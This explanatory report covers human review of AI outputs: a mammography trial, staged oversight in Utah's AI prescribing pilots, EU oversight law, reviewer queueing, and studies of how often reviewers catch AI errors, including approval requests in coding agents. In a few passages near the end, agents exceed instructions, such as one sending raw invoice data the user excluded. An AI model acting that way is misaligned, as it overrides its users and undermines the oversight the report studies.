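A randomised trial avoids the selection problem, because chance decides which process each person receives. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of such a trial in Sweden. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the standard process, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

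An earlier analysis of the trial, which ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises, found that sorting mammograms by risk cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. If workload means the number of readings, the average fell from two per mammogram to about 1.12, so about one mammogram in eight had a second reader.

Radiologists using AI did fewer readings but detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent in the standard group. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates, which means that about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer in each group had a false alarm.

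The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The researchers aimed to show that AI did not raise this rate by more than a set margin, and they did. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference, about 82 women against 93, was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12 per cent fall as an established effect.

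The same figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by 11. So most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and some perhaps never. Finding them early may help many of these women, but a higher detection rate alone does not show how many.

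Even so, this is much stronger evidence for risk sorting than Meta's comparison. The whole process needed far fewer readings and performed at least as well. The trial cannot separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the software's help with detection, because the AI group had both. It also cannot show whether it is safe to release results that nobody has read, as RADAR does with code, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

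### Loosening review in stages

An organisation without such a trial can start by reviewing every output, then reduce the checks as evidence accumulates. Regulators in Utah are trying this with prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments through an app. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system is open only to adults, does not cover severe acne and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. It bases its choice on images of the patient's face and structured clinical data.

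The checks loosen in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review a sample of prescriptions, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

Accounts of the details differ. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. The company describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a monthly 10 per cent sample in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports daily reviews followed by weekly samples.

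The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company must meet targets, including 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state.

### What evidence should permit each step

The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage is weak evidence that the AI system would be safe without review. Physicians must approve every prescription, so the dangerous ones they reject don't cause adverse events. The number of patients is also small. Even if 2 per cent of patients had a serious adverse event, there would be a 13 per cent chance of seeing none among the first 100.

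The agreement target is more informative, because it covers prescriptions that physicians would have stopped. Suppose the company needs agreement in 95 of 100 cases. A system that agrees with physicians 90 per cent of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of passing. One that agrees 96 per cent of the time, roughly the figure Nolla Health gives for earlier cases, has about an 80 per cent chance. The target can therefore screen out a much worse system, but it counts all disagreements equally. Two physicians might reasonably choose different creams for the same patient, while a cream she is allergic to could harm her. A system could meet the target even with an alarming five errors as serious as that in 100 cases.

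An older pilot in Utah deals with this better. Doctronic's AI system has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. The company uses a published medical scale to rate the risk of each disagreement between the system and a clinician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, after about three months, the ratings ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The department had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Clinicians were still authorising every request.

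In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the state's AI prescribing pilot to be suspended. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This is a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it does not show that the next stage would be safe. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* later reported that clinicians agreed with the system in most cases over five months, but the severity of the remaining disagreements matters more than their number.

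The evidence should also cover each kind of case. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a rule that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, whereas Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a check on the first 250 patients in total. If physicians find no serious errors in 250 renewals of one class, they can be fairly confident that the true rate of serious errors in that class is below 1.2 per cent. If the 250 cases are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has only 25, and finding no serious errors in a class would not rule out a rate of 11 per cent.

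An organisation should therefore have enough cases of each kind with no dangerous disagreements before it moves from advance approval to later review. Ideally, the physicians would make their own decision before seeing the system's. The organisation also has to consider what can happen before the review. A patient can stop using a cream that irritates her skin, and Meta's engineers can reverse a faulty change, but a week's delay in review would be unacceptable for a drug that can cause lasting harm in a day.

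The decision to move from reviewing every prescription to reviewing a sample should be based on the prescriptions the system issued by itself. The sample must be large enough to show whether performance gets worse, because a random tenth of a month's prescriptions, like a tenth of a clinic's replies, can easily miss rare errors. Reviewing every case with a side effect helps only if patients report the side effect.

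Organisations also need a rule for when to tighten review again. Under RADAR's rule, a single production incident disqualifies a runbook for 60 days. Utah's officials can modify or cancel the Doctronic pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. If they set a limit in advance, such as one serious error in a monthly sample, they could restore full review without first agreeing on how bad the problem is.

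### Where the law requires a person

In some areas the law sets how much human oversight a system needs, regardless of its risk scores. The Utah pilots depend on agreements that temporarily relax some state rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves federal law in force for the acne pilot and bars Nolla Health from using its user terms to disclaim liability for harm caused by the system's outputs. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

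In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must design them for the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when evidence speaks against it
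- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a high-risk system could use risk sorting if its overseers had these powers. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

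McClune (2026) objects in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how to carry out this oversight or who should do it. Technical standards are meant to help companies understand what they need to do, but the standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. The European Commission gave this delay as its reason for proposing to postpone the rules on high-risk systems.

The postponement is now law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains, it delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include both Article 14 and Article 26. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates:

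- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

According to the National Law Review, employment, education and credit assessment are in the first group and medical devices in the second. An AI system for reading mammograms would therefore probably have until August 2028.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A typical example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation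 that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The article does not set qualifications for the human reviewer.

Article 22 can restrict risk sorting more directly than Article 14 does. If a lender's software decides straightforward applications itself and sends the doubtful ones to staff, every refusal it issues alone is likely to count as a solely automated decision, however small the chance of error. Adding a person who simply follows the software may not change this. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR may also change. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes a separate law, then awaiting final approval, that would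 amend the GDPR.

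## Reviewer workload and delay

Whether a law or a risk score sends a case to a person, that person needs time to deal with it. The work that arrives each hour is the number of outputs, multiplied by the share that the system escalates and by the minutes that each check takes. Dividing it by the reviewers' available time gives their utilisation:

utilisation = (outputs per hour × share escalated × minutes per check) / reviewer minutes available per hour

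Suppose an assistant drafts 60 replies an hour, the system escalates 15 per cent of them and each check takes five minutes. One reviewer would spend 45 minutes of each hour checking the nine escalated replies, so utilisation is 75 per cent. If meetings and breaks leave only 50 minutes of each hour for reviewing, utilisation rises to 90 per cent.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a software team whose AI agents escalate problems to people with limited time. Escalations increase with the amount of work the agents complete, and each piece of work causes more escalations as technical debt (shortcuts and flaws that make code harder to maintain) accumulates. A team that adds agents should therefore expect more review work even if the agents don't become less reliable, as Meta's backlog of unreviewed code changes illustrates.

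### Why delay rises steeply near full capacity

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can handle 12 an hour. The table shows the time from a case's arrival to the end of its check as arrivals approach that limit.

| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Average time to clear a case | Cases that take over an hour | Total time added by one more case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 5% | 1.3 hours |
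| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 37% | 12 hours |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 61% | 48 hours |

The averages follow from a standard queueing formula that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to AI-assisted work:

average wait before the check = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × average length of a check

Here u is utilisation, and v measures how much the lengths of checks vary (the variance of those lengths divided by the square of their average). When v is 1, the wait at nine cases an hour is 3 × 1 × 5, or 15 minutes, and the check itself takes another five minutes.

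The first factor causes the steep rise, growing from 3 at 75 per cent utilisation to 23 at 96 per cent. A reviewer can clear a backlog only in spare time. A reviewer who can handle 12 cases an hour and receives nine has room for three more, so clearing six extra cases after a burst of work takes about two hours. At 11.5 new cases an hour, this takes about 12 hours, and another burst will probably come first. At 12 or more, the queue grows without limit.

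The last column of the table includes the delay to other cases. At nine cases an hour, an additional case spends 20 minutes in the system and delays other cases by a total of about an hour. At 11.5 cases an hour, it spends two hours in the system and delays other cases by a total of 46 hours.

These figures assume one reviewer, cases that arrive randomly and independently, and many short checks with a few very long ones. The share of cases over an hour also assumes that the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. Waits before checks would halve if every check took exactly five minutes, and will be longer if an AI agent submits its work in bursts. The averages are long-run, so at high utilisation a queue that starts empty may take many days to reach them.

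### How faster drafting can lengthen the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can reduce the average time people spend on a task and still make tasks wait longer. This can happen if most AI drafts need only a quick check, but a few errors get past the check and later need long repairs.

Suppose a task takes an average of 12 minutes by hand, with a standard deviation of six minutes. With AI, every task needs a five-minute check and one in 20 later needs another 100 minutes of repair, so the average falls to 10 minutes. But if four tasks arrive each hour, the average wait is 30 minutes by hand and 58 minutes with AI, because the long repairs delay the tasks queued behind them.

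At 4.9 tasks an hour, the comparison reverses. Working by hand takes up 98 per cent of the available time, and the average wait is about six hours, compared with two hours with AI. A team close to its limit can therefore benefit from AI even if AI causes some long repairs. If the team is already over its limit, AI helps only if review and repair together take less time than doing the task by hand, and if enough tasks go through the AI (more than about 55 per cent at 5.5 tasks an hour in this example).

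### Thresholds that respond to the backlog

Because each escalation causes more delay when the queue is congested, the review threshold should rise with the backlog. Saketos and colleagues tested their rule for raising it on questions from medical exams. A small open language model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question 20 times, and the system used agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. Simulated experts, who were always right, reviewed the escalated answers from a queue that could hold eight.

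The researchers compared the rule with an otherwise identical one that ignored the queue unless the queue was full. The table shows each rule's extra loss over 50,000 questions, compared with an ideal policy that was given the model's accuracy at each level of agreement in advance. One wrong answer counts as a loss of 1.

| Chance that the experts finish a review before the next question | Extra cost with the queue-aware rule | Extra cost with the queue-blind rule |
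|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 8,605 |
| 50% | 31 | 585 |
| 70% | 30 | 285 |
| 100% | 42 | 42 |

When the experts finished every review immediately, no queue formed and the rules performed identically. With the slowest experts, rules that ignored the queue kept it full about half the time, so the system often had to release doubtful answers without review. The benefit of taking the queue into account was also much smaller on easy school mathematics questions, because the model answered 95 per cent of them correctly and few answers needed expert review.

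Lykouris and Weng reach a similar policy for content moderation. An automatic decision about a post carries an expected loss for as long as people can see the post. Their algorithm sends the post to a reviewer if that loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. Similar posts are those of the same type or, if there are many types, those that take about as long to review. When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm chooses a post from the group with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how quickly reviewers handle each group.

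In the simulation, reviewers could handle 75 per cent of incoming posts most of the time but only 17 per cent during regular periods of low staffing. The algorithm's losses stayed close to those of a benchmark that planned reviewers' time with full knowledge of arrivals and staffing. Five rules that ignored the current backlog did much worse, including one that adjusted for the known changes in staffing, so planning for the average load was not enough. The simulated reviewers never made mistakes, which favours every rule that uses them.

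Both the queue and the model's reliability may change. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) prove that the best threshold falls when the model starts to make more errors, provided the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion. In their simulation, a rule that responded to both the backlog and the model's reliability cost 55 per cent less than a fixed threshold.

That saving probably exaggerates the benefit. The paper attributes massive queues to the fixed threshold, but reports an average queue of only 0.22 tasks for it, so it was sending almost nothing to the five reviewers. With the stated costs and arrival rates, a fixed threshold that escalated every task with a risk score above 0.3 would keep the reviewers about 70 per cent busy and cost about 23 a minute. The published totals, which their size suggests are also per minute, are 58 for the fixed threshold in the test and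 26 for the adaptive rule. An organisation should therefore first check that its fixed threshold is sensible, since this may save more than making it adaptive.

### When no threshold is enough

Raising the threshold can always shorten the queue, but it does so by releasing riskier outputs without review. Wang and Rachev prove that if cases that need human review arrive faster on average than reviewers can handle them, no policy can both stay within the safety limit and stop the queue from growing. An organisation in this position has to add reviewers or accept fewer tasks.

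A reviewer who can handle the average workload can still fall behind when cases surge. Suppose one reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour and normally receives 10, but a faulty model update raises this to 16 for an eight-hour day. The backlog grows by 32 cases. Once arrivals return to normal, the reviewer can clear only two of these an hour, so the backlog takes another 16 working hours to clear.

Under *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, escalating an action to a human reviewer is ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action. The organisation must then add reviewers, escalate less, ban that kind of action or refuse it by default when nobody can review it in time. Refusing by default stops dangerous actions from going ahead when reviewers are busy, but it also blocks legitimate ones.

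Many checks can finish too late even when the average wait is shorter than the deadline. If a bank can reverse a payment for one hour and its reviewer receives 11 cases an hour, the average wait before a check is 55 minutes, but 37 per cent of checks finish after the hour has passed. The bank should decide what share of late checks it can accept and staff the queue accordingly.

### Giving people the cases where they help most

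When reviewers are scarce, it also matters which cases they receive. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) studies how to divide tasks among people and AI models when each can take only a set share. The best policy gives each task to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price", a penalty that is larger for those in greater demand.

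A model might be right 60 per cent of the time on one case and 80 per cent on another, where a person would be right 65 and 98 per cent of the time respectively. If the model's time is not scarce, but the person's is scarce enough that they should take a case only when they would raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, the person should take the second case, even though the model is more likely to be wrong on the first.

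In practice, neither the accuracies nor the prices are known in advance. The researchers' method estimates accuracy from results and keeps a running count for each worker. The count rises when the worker receives more than the set share of tasks, and a higher count makes further assignments less likely. The method made fewer errors than random assignment in every main test, including one that paired a person with a neural network to identify objects in noisy images. However, random assignment is a weak comparison, and the method received the correct answer immediately after each task. It also limits only the long-run share of work, so a person who receives 10 per cent of all tasks could still have a long queue on a busy afternoon.

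According to *Learning When to Automate* (2026), services such as customer support, IT helpdesks and fraud detection need to decide at the same time how much to automate and how to divide staff among queues, because each decision affects the other. For example, moving an analyst from one fraud queue to another changes how many cases the software should send to each.

### What reviewers report

Bartolucci and Vivo point out that studies of AI at work usually measure tasks completed per hour or average handling time, so they can miss the time other people spend on review and repair. Tate and Yang describe that work from the reviewers' side in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, drawing on an industry panel they held for business students and on conversations with organisations.

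People who know how to prompt AI tools can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject they don't know well. An expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. Tate and Yang estimate that the reviewer's share of the work on a document has risen from about 20 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

The reviewer's share of the work can rise even if each document takes no longer to review. If a report takes eight hours to review and AI cuts the writing time from 32 hours to two, the reviewer's share rises from 20 to 80 per cent. The strain comes from the number of reports. A full-time writer used to take up a quarter of one reviewer's time, but can now produce enough to occupy four reviewers.

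Tate and Yang report burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among experts in the organisations they spoke with. Some reviewers let work through because they cannot keep up. If experts resign, less experienced colleagues who are more willing to trust AI may replace them. Companies that hire fewer juniors may also run short of experts later. The article gives no turnover rates or numbers of reviewers and organisations involved, so it cannot show how common these problems are.

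Turnover can quickly make a queue unmanageable. If five reviewers can each handle 12 cases an hour and 50 cases arrive every hour, the reviewers are busy 83 per cent of the time. If one leaves, the other four can handle only 48 cases an hour, and the backlog grows until the organisation finds a replacement or reduces the work.

### What it costs to shorten the queue

Hiring has the largest effect on delay. At 11.5 cases an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average time to clear a case from two hours to about six and a half minutes. A second reviewer who costs $120 an hour is worth hiring if delaying one case by an hour costs more than about $5.50. Both reviewers would have slightly more than half their time free for work they can interrupt.

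Sharing a queue can reduce delays without new staff. If two reviewers have separate queues, each receiving 11.5 cases an hour, a case takes two hours on average to clear, including the wait. If they share one queue, it takes only about one hour. This only works if both reviewers can handle any case. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the shortage is often of senior reviewers or a few specialists, whom other staff cannot easily replace.

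Escalating fewer cases adds nothing to wages but lets more errors through. Reducing arrivals from 11.5 to nine an hour cuts the average time to 20 minutes. If each of the 2.5 cases no longer reviewed every hour has a 2 per cent chance of a $2,000 error, and the reviewer would have caught 90 per cent of those errors, the change costs $90 an hour on average. At an error rate above about 2.7 per cent, it would cost more than the second reviewer.

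A further simulation by Saketos and colleagues shows how this trade-off can worsen. When they increased the penalty for waiting, their algorithm escalated fewer cases. The first increase cut the average queue from 2.8 cases to 0.75 and lowered the share of correct answers only from 91 to 89 per cent. Increasing the penalty again cut the queue to 0.23 cases, but accuracy dropped to 81 per cent.

Slightly shorter checks can greatly reduce delay. If each check takes four minutes instead of five, the average time to finish a case, including waiting, falls from two hours to 17 minutes when 11.5 cases arrive an hour. Software that puts the relevant evidence beside each draft might save that minute safely. If reviewers save it by rushing, the benefit may not last. Missing one more error in every 100 cases would use up all the time saved if each error took the reviewer 100 minutes to repair. Bartolucci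 and Vivo's model also predicts that reviewers with long queues will check fewer outputs and spend less time on each, even if nobody tells them to hurry.

Reviewing similar cases in batches can save time on switching between tasks, but cases have to wait for a batch to fill. If nine cases arrive an hour, filling a batch of 10 delays each case by 30 minutes on average, which is longer than the 20 minutes it would take to clear a case without batching. At 11.5 an hour, the delay is about 23 minutes. If batching also shortened each check to four minutes, the average time to clear a case at that rate would be roughly an hour, half what it would be without batching. Reviewing many similar cases in a row may also affect accuracy.

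Wu and colleagues tested batching for a different purpose: to decide who should receive each task. Assigning 100 tasks at a time produced slightly fewer errors than assigning them one by one, because the system could compare the tasks before using up anyone's capacity. Medium-sized batches worked best. The system divided the work less steadily when batches were very small, and it waited too long for results that could improve its next assignments when they were very large.

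## How many errors reviewers catch

Most of these queueing studies simulate experts who never make mistakes. Real reviewers miss between about one in eight errors and 19 in 20, depending on the task and how long they have been reviewing. The review threshold depends partly on the share of errors reviewers catch, so an organisation that has never measured that share cannot know which outputs are worth having a person review.

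### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code is an AI coding agent that writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. For a long time, it asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people answer such requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the text of an approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

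Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier that judges each command before it runs blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent), and its performance did not change with session length.

Human review would have added very little to the automated check. The software let 116 of the commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, so together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the software blocked but only 5 per cent of the ones it missed, where a second check would have been useful.

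The rate for developers at work may differ from 13.6 per cent. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Someone in charge of a live database might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison of early and late requests compares different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's position was random, and testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start.

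Anthropic also doesn't report the false alarms in this experiment. A check that blocked every command would have a catch rate of 100 per cent but be useless. The company says about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, so the software evidently lets most work proceed. This figure doesn't show how many blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Still, the gap is very large. If developers caught dangerous commands in their own projects at five times the testers' rate, they would catch 68 per cent, still far fewer than the software.

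The company's figures from real use also favour the automated check, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose the mode themselves, so people who approve commands by hand may also do different kinds of work.

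### Approval fatigue and the ways around it

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person approves many similar requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported an approval rate of 93 per cent in March, and the company reported 97 per cent in August. A high approval rate, like a low override rate, is not enough to show inattention, because most commands are harmless. The fall in the catch rate during a session is stronger evidence of inattention, despite doubts about which reviewers reached the later requests.

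*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a long run of approvals does not show growing trust. A tool that treats those approvals as the user's preference and stops asking could remove checks the user still wants.

Fatigue cannot account for most of the misses in Anthropic's experiment. About 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. If testers had stayed that alert throughout, the overall catch rate would have been 17 per cent instead of 13.6.

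Many users avoid the burden of approval requests by switching them off. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. About 62 per cent of users had either bypassed the requests altogether or turned off future requests for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests bypassed.

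Smaller studies describe the same habits. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval. These users knew it was risky, but otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

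Users who turn off approval may still be watching the agent. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) indicate that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from approving each action (being "in" the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on" the loop). The data do not show whether they catch more errors this way.

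### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of requests to carry out a single action and 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users may reject a plan that contains no error because they prefer another design, whereas a command that lists the files in a folder leaves little to disagree about. The difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't show that people review plans 13 times as carefully.

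Even so, the difference suggests that people use their judgement when they can answer the question. Users can judge a plan because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to achieve, and they know what they want. A command is harder to judge because it describes a mechanism. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so users can't tell from the command what it will do.

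An experiment on the wording of requests supports this explanation. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions. In one case, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

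Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
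| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, but after statistical adjustment the plausible range ran from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. People took a few seconds less with the statement than with the log.

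Better requests also take longer to read. The last version took 17 seconds more than the first, or 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 requests. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions and had little time to get tired, so the benefit might shrink over a working day.

Some later checks are still needed after a reviewer approves a plan, because the agent may depart from it. A plan to send the auditor summary totals would have looked fine. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. It would make sense to ask the reviewer to approve the plan, and to ask again before any action that affects the outside world or can't be undone, stating plainly what will happen.

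### Physicians with a failing AI

Automation bias can affect even a reviewer who is rested and looking closely at the case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

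Wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a good system deteriorates. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help, and told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the AI's accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

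The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so the physicians caught 58 per cent of the AI's errors there. Half the sounds were normal, and a physician who guessed at random would have scored about 50 per cent.

In the first block, physicians scored 81 per cent, while the AI they were supervising scored 90 per cent. Even if they caught none of its errors, they must have given a wrong answer on at least 9 per cent of the cases it had right. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians did without it.

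Half the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their classification. This is a popular remedy for automation bias because reviewers examine the evidence before the AI's answer can influence them. It did not improve accuracy, as this group scored 52 per cent in the last block, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 per cent. With only 24 physicians in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The plausible effect of judging first in that block ranges from 27 points worse to 2 points better, so a worthwhile benefit is unlikely.

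The initial answers of the physicians who judged first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. But the physicians became less confident in those answers, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians mistakenly doubted themselves rather than the AI.

Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. A hospital therefore cannot count on its doctors to report such a decline, even if they are correcting some of the AI's mistakes. To detect it, someone has to compare error rates across many cases.

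This was a laboratory task without patients, and 18 of the participants were final-year medical students. The AI's performance also declined much faster than it would in most real systems. A slower decline might be harder to notice, but doctors in a clinic would have other information about the patient to weigh against a wrong answer.

### Accepting fair and discriminatory advice alike

Reviewers can fail to correct an AI system even when they do not trust it too much. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people stop an AI system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were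 real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI, which favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

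The professionals followed the two systems equally often. They had tended to favour women without AI, but they discriminated against women and Italians when using the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Changing the model therefore reduced discrimination more than warning the reviewers did.

The professionals showed what Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They also rejected good and bad advice at the same rate. A reviewer who rejects 45 per cent of all advice, good or bad, adds only noise to the decisions, because the catch rate and the false alarm rate are both 45 per cent.

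A rested and attentive reviewer could make the same mistake. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the work for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

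### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Most experiments contain far more errors than ordinary work does. Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers 409,000 decisions, about 34 per cent of them on dangerous commands. The average player caught two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Players knew that threats were coming and had no other work to finish.

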